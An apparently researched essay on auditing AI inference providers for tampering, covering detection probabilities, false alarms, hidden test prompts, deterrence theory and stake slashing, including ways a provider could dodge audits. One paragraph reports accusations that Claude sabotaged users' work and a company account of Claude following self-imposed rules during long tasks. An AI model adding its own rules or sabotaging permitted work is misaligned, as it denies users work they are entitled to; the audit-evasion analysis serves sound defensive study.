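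Auditing only some replies lowers the chance of catching tampering further when each audit checks only part of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide a 70-billion-parameter model's computation into 163 parts. The provider always proves the two parts that connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 3/161 chance of selecting it, or 1.9%. A 50% chance of catching the same kind of cheating would require 37 independent audits, and a 95% chance would require 160. If the client audits only 1% of replies, the chance of catching the false part in any one reply falls to 0.019%.

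Lim and Yong, whose company plans to deploy the scheme, also combine up to twelve requests in one proof to reduce overhead. One random draw then covers the whole batch, so the client can't count each request as a separate chance to catch the provider.

### Checks that miss some tampering

Real checks sometimes fail to recognise an altered output. If a check flags one with probability $d$, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ becomes

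$$P = 1-(1-cd)^k$$

If an auditor checks a random 1% of outputs ($c = 1\%$) and the check detects every altered output it examines, the chance of catching a provider that altered 100 outputs is 63%. If the check misses half of the altered outputs it examines, the chance falls to 39%.

A check that misses most tampered replies can still expose frequent cheating if it is run on enough requests. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. At that 10% rate, a check that detects only 1% of tampered replies will catch the provider in one audit out of 1,000 on average, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Their check compares the token probabilities from the provider's model with those from a full-precision copy. It flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies computed with 8-bit numbers, and between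 42% and 99% of replies from a smaller model.

A check that recognises only 1% of altered replies is of little use against a provider that alters ten replies in a million. Auditing all one million would still have less than a 10% chance of flagging any of the ten. Guo and colleagues analyse only providers that cheat to save computing or to bill for more tokens, so their analysis doesn't cover this kind of provider.

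More audits don't help if the check can't detect the change. A fingerprint that accepts any text the promised model has processed will accept a substituted account number every time, so $d = 0$. Jin and colleagues found that, with 16-bit numbers, their own method couldn't reliably separate attacks from honest runs at any threshold, because rounding differences between honest runs were often as large as the activation changes an attacker would need to alter the model's output. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences were far smaller than the changes in any successful attack they found.

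### Why most alarms can be false

Checks can also flag honest outputs. Suppose a client audits 1% of the million replies, and the false alarm rate $f$ is 0.1%. The client would check 10,000 replies and could expect about ten false alarms. If the provider altered ten of the million replies, the client could expect to check only 0.1 of them. Even if the check flags every altered reply it examines, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

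In general, if $q$ is the share of outputs that the provider altered,

$$\Pr(\text{altered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{qd}{qd+(1-q)f}$$

The audit rate does not appear in this formula, so auditing more replies does not change the chance that an alarm is real. Auditing all one million replies would catch the ten altered ones but also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. For the provider that substitutes 30% of its replies, more than 99% of alarms from the same check would be real.

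A second check on the flagged replies can remove most of the false alarms with little extra work. If it also has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.01. The expected number of altered replies flagged stays at 0.1, so a reply that fails both checks is about 91% likely to be altered.

That improvement disappears if the errors repeat. A false alarm may come from a near-tie between two tokens or from a difference between the provider's GPU and the verifier's, and repeating the replay on the same machine will probably give the same result. If half of the false alarms repeat, five remain, and a reply that fails twice is still only about 2% likely to be altered. The client needs a second check that doesn't make the same errors as the first, such as a replay on the provider's type of GPU or a full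 cryptographic proof.

Repeated alarms can also come from a real difference that isn't malicious. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies serving the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because the companies used different precision or GPU software. Further tests would keep flagging those pairs without showing whether any company had broken a promise.

An auditor can also wait for several alarms before acting. Guo and colleagues propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a provider only after four or more alarms in one day. They estimate that an honest provider would have at most a one in ten million chance of being rejected on a given day, while one that cheated on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance and would almost certainly be rejected within a month. But the four-alarm threshold that protects honest providers also misses rare tampering, because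 a provider that alters ten replies in a million would almost never cause four alarms in 3,000 audits.

Guo and colleagues' estimate also depends on a false alarm rate below one in 100,000, which is hard to measure. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 honest replies without a false alarm. They tested only thousands, found no false alarms, and extrapolated from the most extreme honest results.

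An honest provider that is tested every day has many chances to fail by accident. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an audit for overbilling that limits the chance of a false accusation to 5% over its whole run. The replay monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also limits this chance over its whole run.

### Hidden test requests

All these calculations assume that the provider cannot tell which replies the client will check. If the client audited every hundredth reply, a provider that knew this could answer those honestly and alter any of the others with no chance of being caught.

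An auditor can hide test requests with known answers among ordinary ones so that the provider can't tell which are tests. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed hidden test items called ringers, whose answers the organiser has already computed, for large computations shared among many untrusted computers whose owners might claim payment for work they had skipped. If the organiser hides three ringers in a participant's work and the participant does only half of it, the participant has a one in eight chance of finding all three.

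A client can test an AI provider in a similar way, using prompts for which it has trusted replies, as long as the provider doesn't recognise them. *KBF* makes its prompts harder to recognise by generating fresh, harmless factual questions for each audit. In simulations, it detected 95% of services that sent 15% of requests to a substitute model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the auditor has collected reference answers.

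Even tests that a provider can't distinguish from real requests will miss tampering that targets another account or is triggered by a condition the tests don't meet. A company worried that its payments will be targeted could send test payments from its own account, but it would have to guess what condition triggers the tampering.

Hidden tests are much stronger if the provider cannot read the requests. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses secure two-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets the server run its model without seeing the inputs or the results. A client with 512 inputs sends each of them five times, adds 100 public examples with known answers, and shuffles all 2,660. It accepts the results only if the server does well enough on the public examples and gives the same answer to all five copies of each input. To change one answer unnoticed, the server would have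 to alter all five copies in the same way without knowing which they were. The chance of any such cheating succeeding is at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion.

This method covers every real input, so it can catch even a single altered answer, but each input requires about 5.2 computations. Dong and colleagues tested it on classifiers, which give one fixed answer per input. An ordinary-sized image classifier took 8.7 minutes per image over a long-distance connection. An LLM would need far more computation, and the five copies would match only if its output were reproducible.

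### Choosing after the output is fixed

The client doesn't need to disguise test requests if it audits replies to real ones and chooses which to check after receiving them. By then, the provider has also committed to anything else the check needs, such as the sampling seed. Even if the provider knows that the client audits 1% of its replies, it has to decide whether to alter a reply before anyone has chosen the sample.

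The random choice of which parts to check must come from the client or another source that the provider cannot influence. Some proof systems instead compute it from the provider's own commitment, so a dishonest provider can discard an unfavourable sample and try again. In Lim and Yong's test with GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. In their 70-billion-parameter setup, the random sample covers only three of 161 parts, so a provider hiding one false part would need 1.02 attempts on average to get a sample that misses it.

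Drawing the sample from a fresh outside random number prevents this, if each request has only one accepted commitment and a retry doesn't lead to a new draw. The provider could also refuse to cooperate after seeing which reply the client has chosen to audit. Lim and Yong let each service decide how to treat a refusal, but if the client ignores refusals, the provider can easily avoid detection by refusing.

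Jin and colleagues point out that a provider that sees audits while work is still under way may also learn which parts the client tends to check, and then alter other parts. They recommend waiting until all the commitments are in before auditing. A service that runs continuously has no natural end, but the client could collect a day's replies before choosing which to check, or check them on its own computers, where the provider cannot see the audits.

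### Checking the outputs that matter most

A client can audit some kinds of replies at a higher rate than others. Suppose 1,000 of the million replies contain payment instructions, and the provider has altered ten of those. If the client can audit 10,000 replies, it could check all 1,000 that contain payment instructions and still audit 0.9% of the rest. It would then be certain to check an altered reply, compared with a 9.6% chance if it chose all 10,000 at random.

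This also makes alarms more reliable, because altered replies are much more common among the payments. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the client would expect ten real alarms and one false one from the payments, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real, compared with 1% before.

Clients cannot easily tell in advance which outputs matter. A payment or a command is easy to recognise, but a recommendation to choose one supplier, or a line of code that creates a security hole, may look routine. A provider that knows the client checks every payment can tamper with these routine-looking outputs instead.

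Checking a reply before the client acts on it can prevent harm that a later check may only reveal, such as a diverted payment that may by then be impossible to recover. But checking first delays the action. A replay adds only a brief delay, while a FlashProve proof of a short request adds about a minute. Guo and colleagues' check, which recomputes the reply in a TEE on an ordinary processor, takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply, so checking a ten-second reply would take roughly 1 to 2.5 hours.

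*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that treats each result as provisional for a fixed period. During that time, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen computers to repeat the calculation, or begin a formal challenge before a larger group. The service uses deterministic software on a single type of GPU, so an honest repeat should match exactly. Alves and colleagues consider verification most valuable when an output triggers an irreversible action. But the client would have to wait for the period to end before taking such an action, and even then the result may have gone unchallenged only because nobody checked it.

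At the cost ratios given earlier, replaying 1% of the replies would add about $20 to $33 in computing costs to the $10,000 bill for a million replies. Replaying enough to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten altered replies would cost about $740 to $1,230, and replaying all million would cost $2,000 to $3,300. These figures assume that the client can run the model as cheaply as the provider, but few clients can.

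Auditing after the fact also requires keeping records of every request until the client has chosen which to check. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method stores up to about one kilobyte per token in addition to the text, or 400 gigabytes for a million 400-token replies. An outside auditor who checks important replies more often also sees the most sensitive ones more often. EigenAI encrypts its records and divides the key among several parties so that no single one can read them. It decrypts the records only inside TEEs, so the client has to trust that hardware.

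A client that notices a missing payment can also use stored records to check the reply that caused it. This helps only if the client notices the harm, suspects the reply and still has the record.

Random audits alone do little to deter a tamperer that needs to succeed only once. The chance of catching it is at most the audit rate $c$, and lower if the check sometimes misses tampering. At an audit rate of 1%, a provider that alters a single reply to steal a password has at least a 99% chance of escaping detection, no matter how many honest replies the client checks.

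## The argument that the risk of being caught deters tampering

An audit that would probably miss a single altered reply can still deter tampering, if the provider thinks the risk of being caught isn't worth taking. Cryptographers formalized this idea in 2007, in work on how parties who distrust each other can compute something together.

### Covert adversaries

Designers of such protocols had mostly prepared for one of two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn other parties' secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. Protocols that withstood only semi-honest parties were fast but gave weak protection, and those that withstood malicious ones were usually too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, described a party in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat in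 any way but reluctant to be caught. They thought this described many companies and institutions, for which the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

A covert adversary may still accept some risk if the benefit is large enough. The definition therefore includes a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

Aumann and Lindell's example protocol lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs. One party sends a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the calculation that the other can run without learning the sender's input. A dishonest sender could scramble a different calculation, so the sender has to prepare two circuits. The receiver picks one at random to inspect and runs the other. If one of the two is false, the receiver has a 1/2 chance of inspecting it, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. With ten circuits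 and nine inspections, a single false circuit goes undetected only if it is the one not inspected, so $\varepsilon = 9/10$. The journal version, Aumann and Lindell (2010), also accounts for cheating through the inputs, which lowers these values slightly. Reaching 1/2 then takes three circuits, and ten give just under 9/10.

Aumann and Lindell require that if an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability $p$, the honest parties catch it with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. They first considered requiring the honest parties to catch any cheating adversary with probability at least $\varepsilon$, but this is impossible if the adversary cheats less often than that. For example, suppose an adversary cheats in 1% of runs and $\varepsilon = 1/2$. The first requirement would be to catch it in at least half of all runs, while the one they adopted is to catch it in at least 0.5%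 of them.

If a client audits replies at random, $\varepsilon$, the probability of detecting an alteration given that a reply has been altered, is the audit rate times the chance that the check recognises the alteration. It does not depend on how often the provider tampers.

The definition allows some cheating to succeed. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, up to half of all attempts go undetected, and even a detected attempt may already have done its damage. In the weakest of the three versions, the adversary can also see the other party's input before deciding whether to cheat, and some inputs make the risk more worthwhile. In the strongest version, the adversary must decide without seeing the input and gains nothing if it is caught. Aumann and Lindell compare letting a caught adversary keep its gains to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. Ordinary AI services resemble the weakest version,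 because the provider sees the prompt before deciding whether to tamper and may profit from tampering before anyone checks.

### Proof that convinces a third party

In the original definition, only the victim learns who cheated. Anyone can invent a record of a conversation, so an outsider cannot tell a real complaint from a false one. Asharov and Orlandi pointed out in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this matters most when a powerful company cheats a private citizen, who is unlikely to be believed without proof.

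In some protocols, an honest party that catches a cheater gets a certificate of cheating, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check. Nobody can make a valid certificate against an innocent party, and publishing a certificate does not reveal the honest party's private input.

If the sender only signed each message, it could cheat and then stop replying once it saw that the receiver had chosen to check the false circuit. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol therefore requires the sender to supply signed answers to every possible choice. The receiver can read only the answer it chose, and the sender never learns which one that was, so the sender has to decide whether to risk being caught before it knows which circuit the receiver will check. Supplying the signed answers adds little overhead, and Asharov and Orlandi expect that fear of public exposure would let designers use a lower $\varepsilon$.

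### When cheating stops paying

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for tampering. Let $G$ be what the provider gains by tampering instead of behaving honestly, and $L$ what it loses if the client catches it. If it keeps the gain either way, tampering is worth $G - \varepsilon L$ on average, so deterrence requires

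$$\varepsilon L \ge G$$

If it forfeits the gain when caught, tampering is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon L$, and deterrence requires

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Asharov and Orlandi derive the second condition in different notation. Suppose an altered reply is worth $10,000 to the provider and being caught costs it $40,000. Deterrence then needs an $\varepsilon$ of 25% if the provider keeps the $10,000 when caught, and 20% if it forfeits it. If the reply is worth $50,000 instead, no value of $\varepsilon$ is enough if the provider keeps the gain, but 56% is enough if it forfeits it.

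The two hypothetical providers described earlier each gain $2,400 from a million replies. If the client audits 1% of replies with a perfect check, it will almost certainly catch the provider that uses a cheaper model for 30% of them, so losing anything over $2,400 if caught would deter that provider. The client has only a 9.6% chance of catching the provider that alters ten replies, so that provider's loss would have to exceed about $25,000 to deter it.

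### Six premises

The argument that this risk keeps providers honest depends on six premises:

1. Somebody detects the tampering.
2. They can tell it from a fault.
3. They blame the right party.
4. They can prove it to others.
5. The penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain.
6. The tamperer considers the risk before acting.

Similarly, the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, then of prosecution after arrest, then of conviction and of a sentence. Suppose a client detects half of all alterations, can rule out a fault in half of those, identifies the right party in 80% of the rest and can prove half of what remains. Only 10% of alterations then lead to a penalty, so the penalty has to be ten times the gain. If every detected alteration led to a penalty, twice the gain would be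 enough.

### Detection

A light audit will usually miss a single altered reply, and a provider that escapes detection may come to see the risk as even smaller. Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's finding that people who have avoided arrest come to see it as less likely. Similarly, a provider that has altered a few replies without being caught has good reason to think the client checks less than it claims.

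However, tampering that today's audit misses can still be caught later. If the client keeps its records and knows the sampling seed, it can replay the reply years later because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, the output tokens themselves serve as evidence. Checking every payment or command before acting on it also raises $\varepsilon$ to nearly 1 for those outputs if the check is good, but not for advice that looks routine.

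### Malice or fault

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol practically never accuse an honest party, because a cheater could otherwise blame an accusation on a "protocol anomaly". They also reject computer crashes as an excuse, since an honest party can save its messages to disk and resume where it stopped. Current AI services cannot meet this standard, because even honest providers round numbers differently, use the wrong settings and release software with bugs.

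*Ventor-QTest* (2026) divides provider behaviour into five classes, from honest differences in software to routing that detects test prompts. One class is intermittent degradation, in which a service usually runs the right model but occasionally uses a badly altered copy. Either a dishonest provider or a faulty router could cause this. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, which at first affected about 0.8% of one model's requests, looked much the same from outside. Willison (2025) noted that users had accused the company of degrading its models to save money, which it denied. When complaints returned in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* said the company had immediately confirmed that its inference systems were unaffected, which no customer could have done.

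A similar dispute broke out in November 2026, when users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work, including AI research. Company spokesperson Edwin Arbus denied this and attributed some of the behaviour to overcaution, saying Claude kept following rules it had made for itself during long tasks (凤凰网, *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练*, 2026). Users could not check the denial, and some accusers relied on Claude's own admissions. Drew Breunig, a software company founder, replied that questioning a model proves nothing, because it will almost always apologise, even when it made the right choice. Fable 5's earlier hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic says it removed in June, made the accusation easier to believe (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026).

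Some tampering leaves no evidence in any single reply. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party that should send a fair coin flip but makes 1 twice as likely as 0. A fair flip could also have produced any given 1. Similarly, a provider that reruns a model until it recommends a favoured supplier can claim that the reply came from an ordinary run, unless the client can check the seed.

A replay can at least rule out rounding as the explanation for a mismatch. Guo and colleagues argue that rounding errors follow a stable, predictable distribution, so substitution and heavy quantization can be distinguished from them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found a similar gap in files of quantized weights. Honestly rebuilding a file on a different machine changes some weights slightly, while the smallest deliberate change to a weight in one common 4-bit format is roughly 20 times as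 large. However, the differences between honest rebuilds varied by an order of magnitude depending on the pair of machines, so the smallest amount of tampering an auditor could detect varied too.

Ruling out rounding doesn't show intent, because a bug can also cause large errors. Who benefits from the error is better evidence. A bug might garble an account number, but it is very unlikely to produce the working account number of an employee's friend. This evidence is weaker when the error changes one supplier's name to another's, because a bug could easily do that.

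A contract can avoid the question of intent by penalising every departure from the promised computation, but then honest providers pay for false alarms. In *TAO* (2025), a design for settling disputes about AI computations, honest work is worthwhile only if the payment covers the computing and the expected loss from wrongful penalties. In the earlier audit of 10,000 replies, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produced about ten false alarms. A penalty of $25,000 for each would cost an honest provider $250,000, or 25 times its computing bill.

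The client could instead penalise only alarms beyond the number it expects from an honest provider. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested this approach on AI agents selling goods in a simulated market. Reputation penalties still limited lying when complaints were unreliable, except where lies were hardly more likely than honest behaviour to draw complaints. But a seller could avoid any penalty by lying rarely enough to keep complaints within the expected number, and a provider that tampers rarely could do the same.

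### Blaming the right party

When a request passes through a relay, the relay and the provider can blame each other unless the provider signs its tool calls. Liu and colleagues found that none of the major providers did. Asharov and Orlandi solve the equivalent problem by having each party register a public key and sign what it sends. But a key identifies a person only if somebody has checked who owns it. Most operators of the shadow APIs described earlier did not clearly identify themselves, and an anonymous operator could start again under a new name.

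Signatures cannot show who inside a provider changed a reply. If an intruder was responsible, the penalty falls on a provider that gained nothing. Penalising the provider may still be justified, because it controls the servers and can restrict access to them. The penalty then deters carelessness by the provider, which has to find its own way to deter the tamperer.

### Convincing anyone else

A statistical test gives third parties poor proof of tampering, because an accuser could send thousands of requests and publish only the few strangest replies. An accuser could also frame a provider by editing a reply before publishing it.

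Stronger evidence would contain the signed request and reply, along with the provider's commitments to the model and the seed, so that a judge could replay the computation. For a closed model, the judge would need access to the weights. The provider could refuse to cooperate, so the contract has to set a deadline and treat silence as failure. The evidence might contain the client's medical or business information. Asharov and Orlandi's certificate protects such data, but their protocol would need far too much computation for a large model. A client could limit the disclosure by showing the evidence only to a judge or an auditor bound to secrecy.

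*PRETTINESS* (Vakarjuk and Pankova, 2026) relies on this kind of proof in a system for storing digital identity documents. It assumes that the institution running the server cares about its reputation and will not cheat if someone could prove it to a third party. In one case, the server could hide the revocation of a document, but the person who revoked it and the person checking it could expose this by comparing records. The assumption does not account for how likely those two people are to compare them.

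### A penalty larger than the gain

Becker showed that a government can save money by cutting police and raising fines in proportion, because an offender who is indifferent to risk considers only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A client could likewise audit very little and demand a huge penalty in the contract.

The required penalties soon become unrealistic. If a single diverted payment is worth $100,000 and the client audits 1% of replies, the provider must stand to lose $10 million. For proofs that sample only three of 161 parts of a computation, Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain if the client audits every reply, and 537 times if it audits 10% of them. These figures assume, among other things, that the provider can't choose the random numbers or submit several versions of its record. A small host may own less than the penalty,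 which limits how much it can lose.

But a large provider caught tampering with one client's replies risks losing its business with all the others, as well as having to pay a fine. If the provider has paid a deposit in advance, the client can claim it even if the provider refuses to pay the fine.

### Certainty against severity

Under the rule $\varepsilon L \ge G$, a 1% chance of losing $1 million deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $20,000. Evidence about crime suggests that people respond differently to these two risks. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

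Nagin's evidence on the severity of punishment comes from natural comparisons and one experiment. In California, the threat of at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence reduced arrests among people with two such convictions by about 20%. In Florida, offending did not clearly drop at age 18, when penalties rise sharply. In the experiment, by contrast, the imminent threat of a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if an unpleasant consequence follows, though that consequence need not be severe.

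Larger changes in policing had clearer effects. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, rose less.

In Becker's model, offenders who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. If tamperers respond the same way, a client that halves its audits and doubles the penalty will deter them less, even though the expected penalty $\varepsilon L$ stays the same.

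The comparison is limited because most of this research concerns individuals and crimes such as theft and assault, while tampering is closer to fraud. OJP, part of the US Justice Department, says harsher sentences fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. A company with lawyers is likely to know them better. Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, and finds little evidence that better investigation afterwards has much effect. Checking a payment before sending it resembles police presence, while replaying last month's replies is more like investigation.

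Studies of corporate crime are a better match. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined the results of 58 of them. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied between studies. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. CrimeSolutions, a US government site, reports that ten studies of punitive sanctions together showed no significant effect on offending by companies. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on the same research, describes inspections as especially important to deterrence through detection. This supports frequent audits over rare ones with large fines. But an AI client usually sees only text, whereas inspectors can often enter a factory and demand its records.

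Aumann and Lindell's detection guarantee covers all adversaries, including those who ignore the risk of being caught or don't mind it, but it deters only those who want to avoid being caught.

### Five tamperers

The argument is strongest for a well-known host that quantizes a model or substitutes a cheaper one to cut costs. Because it has to cheat often to save much, even light auditing will probably catch it, and it could then lose customers. Its best defence is to blame a software setting, but comparing it with other hosts of the same model can weaken that excuse. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* describes such comparisons as the hardest signal for a cheating provider to evade. An anonymous reseller with few assets is harder to deter.

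A rogue employee keeps the gain from tampering, while the employer bears most of the loss. The employee is deterred by the risk of being personally identified and then dismissed or prosecuted. Identification depends on the company's internal records, which clients cannot see. xAI, for example, did not name the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. An employee may also destroy the evidence, as in the backdoor attack that Jin and colleagues describe. A company can improve its chances of identifying the employee by requiring a second person to approve changes and keeping logs that staff cannot edit.

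An intruder has no customers to lose and may live where the police cannot reach them. Penalties on the provider can even make matters worse, because larger penalties increase the damage an intruder can do. A competitor or a hostile government that wants to ruin a provider could break in, alter some replies and make sure that clients find out.

A government can order a provider to tamper. The provider compares the risk of complying, $\varepsilon L$, with the penalty for refusing, which might be a fine, the loss of its licence or the arrest of its staff. It will probably comply if the penalty is worse. The government may also order the provider to keep the change secret and may shield it from lawsuits, which lowers both $\varepsilon$ and $L$. Strong verification still gives the provider an argument against the order. If clients accept only software that appears in a public log, the provider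 can truthfully say it cannot serve one of them a special version in secret.

A provider that is about to close has little future business to lose, so one large theft on its last day may be worth the risk. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* calculates how much a provider must value its future income for deterrence to work, and finds that a larger deposit can compensate when the provider values that income too little. The client has to hold the larger deposit in advance, because it usually learns of the closure too late to ask for one.

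## Deposits and fines: how large a penalty must be

Several AI services built on blockchains require the provider to lock up a deposit, called a stake, before it serves anyone. Other computers recompute a random share of its outputs. If they find cheating, a program on the blockchain takes part of the stake, a penalty known as slashing.

Some of these services rely on restaking. People who have already deposited money to help secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same deposit to another service and accept that this service can slash it too. A new service can get a large stake this way without raising new money, but the same deposit may back several services.

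### A dispute on EigenAI

EigenAI, described earlier for its provisional results, uses restaked deposits. Suppose a betting site asks its model whether some event happened, and the provider changes the answer from "no" to "yes" because it has money on the outcome. In the design by Alves and colleagues, a dispute would go like this:

1. The client's signed request fixes everything that could affect the output, including the model, the software, the type of GPU and the random seed.
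2. The provider returns "yes", signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted record of both.
3. Someone who doubts the answer asks a few randomly chosen computers to repeat the request. This light audit cannot lead to slashing. But if the repeat gives "no", anyone can file a full challenge.
4. A larger committee, chosen in proportion to stake, repeats the request inside TEEs. Each member votes on whether its output matches the provider's byte for byte.
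5. If at least two thirds vote that it matches, "yes" stands. Otherwise the provider loses stake, and the committee's majority answer replaces its own.

The challenger and the committee share part of the slashed money, and the rest is destroyed or goes to a common treasury. The rules set nothing aside for victims, so the betting site's customers would get money only if they brought the challenge themselves.

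The design relies on honest parties controlling at least two thirds of the verifiers' stake, because votes from just over a third of the committee are enough to slash an honest provider, even if everyone else confirms its answer.

When EigenAI launched in September 2025, no stake was at risk. EigenCloud, the platform that offers it, set aside tens of millions of its EIGEN tokens as a sign of commitment, but planned to expose stake to slashing only at a later general release. It advised against using the service in production until then. EigenCloud's documentation page *Verify Signature* lists the developer, Eigen Labs, as the operator that signs every response, so the company that designed the penalties was also the provider. EigenCloud's *eigenverify overview* describes the dispute service in the future tense.

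### A dispute on VeriLLM

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a network in which strangers' computers serve a model together and check each other's work. The network uses public randomness to choose which computers generate each reply and which verify it. The verifiers run a parallel pass over the finished text and compare activations, allowing for rounding. Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the compute used for inference, far less than the fifth to a third implied by Karvonen and colleagues' ratio.

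A small committee may contain a dishonest majority by chance. If 60% of all verifiers are honest, a committee of five has a dishonest majority 32% of the time and could reject a correct reply. The provider can then appeal once to a larger committee. In an example from the paper, an accepted reply earns the provider 6 units and a rejected one costs it 2. An appeal costs 8, which the provider gets back if it wins, so a failed appeal leaves it 10 units down. If the larger committee accepts the reply with probability $p$, appealing is worthwhile when

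$$6p - 10(1-p) > -2$$

which means $p > 1/2$. An honest provider should therefore appeal and a dishonest one should not, as long as most verifiers in the whole network are honest. By the paper's formula, a committee of 231 would reach the right verdict at least 99% of the time if 60% of verifiers are honest.

With these numbers, an honest provider can expect to earn about 5.9 units per reply, and a dishonest one, helped by the dishonest verifiers, about 0.5. Cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than the difference, about 5.4 units, which is nearly the whole fee. That is enough to deter most attempts to save on computing, but it may not deter a provider from diverting a payment, because the payment's value is unrelated to the fee.

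### One cheat and one penalty

The usual test of whether a stake is large enough considers a single cheat. Let $c$ be the audit rate, $\alpha$ the share of the stake that the service slashes, $S$ the stake, and $\Delta$ what the provider saves by cheating once. The average penalty is $c\alpha S$, so cheating does not pay if

$$c\alpha S \ge \Delta$$

This is the general rule for deterrence, with $c$ as the chance of being caught and $\alpha S$ as the loss. If the service audits 1% of replies and slashes 20% of the stake, a provider that saves $1 per cheat must stake $500. The hypothetical provider that saves 0.8 cents per substitution would need to stake only $4.

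Four dollars is too little. If that provider used the cheaper model for all its million replies, it would save $8,000 and lose at most $4.

### Why a shrinking stake deters less

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (August 2026) calculates how much the usual test leaves out. If a service slashes 20% of the remaining stake each time, a $500 stake falls to $400, then $320, then $256. The penalties shrink, but the provider still saves the same amount each time it cheats.

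Let $\delta$ be the chance that the provider is still in business with the service in the next round. After $t$ rounds of constant cheating, the expected stake is $S(1-c\alpha)^t$. Adding up all rounds gives total expected savings of $\Delta/(1-\delta)$ and total expected penalties of $c\alpha S/(1-\delta(1-c\alpha))$. The penalties are at least as large as the savings only if

$$c\alpha S \ge \Delta\left(1+\frac{\delta c\alpha}{1-\delta}\right)$$

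Dividing both sides by $c\alpha$ makes the meaning clearer:

$$S \ge \frac{\Delta}{c\alpha} + \frac{\delta\Delta}{1-\delta}$$

The stake has to cover the amount from the usual test plus everything the provider expects to save in later rounds. For $c = 1\%$, $\alpha = 20\%$ and $\Delta = \$1$:

| Chance of continuing $\delta$ | Expected number of rounds | Multiplier | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
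| 0.95 | 20 | 1.038 | $519 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.198 | $599 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.0 | $1,499 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 21.0 | $10,499 |

The multiplier grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1, so how much the correction matters depends on what counts as a round. The paper uses one day and puts $\delta$ between 0.92 and 0.98, although its estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day implies a range of about 0.985 to 0.995. It also notes that a provider may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before leaving. If the service can slash the provider after any query, each query is effectively a round, and the required stake is many times larger than the usual test gives.

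At $\delta = 0.95$, the paper estimates that constant cheating would raise a provider's income by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on a third service, Sertn. These figures are probably too high, because the formula behind them applies only to a stake that barely passes the usual test. At the audit and slashing rates above, if cheating saves a quarter of the fee, that stake is 125 times the fee and the formula gives a profit of only 0.9%.

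The paper estimates that real stakes are 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee. With a stake of 1,000 fees and $\delta = 0.95$, a provider that always cheated would lose more in penalties than it earned. But if the provider expects to answer 10,000 queries and each one is a round, it could save 2,500 fees while risking only 1,000, so cheating would be profitable again.

The calculation assumes that verifiers are honest, audits are always correct, and the provider never tops up its stake. If the service made the provider restore the stake after every penalty, each act of cheating would risk the full amount, and the usual test would be enough.

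Expelling a provider whose stake falls too low makes almost no difference in the paper's model, because expulsion takes at least 1,000 rounds on average and the provider expects to stay for only 12 to 50 rounds. But a provider that handles thousands of queries a day, with a possible penalty after each, could be expelled within a day and lose all its future fees.

Taking the whole stake at the first offence also closes the gap. A provider caught once has no stake left and can't keep cheating, so $cS \ge \Delta$ is enough and the required stake falls from $500 to $100. In the paper's simulations, cheaters facing this rule ended up 84% to 87% worse off than honest providers. Services avoid the rule because an honest provider would lose its entire stake after a single false alarm.

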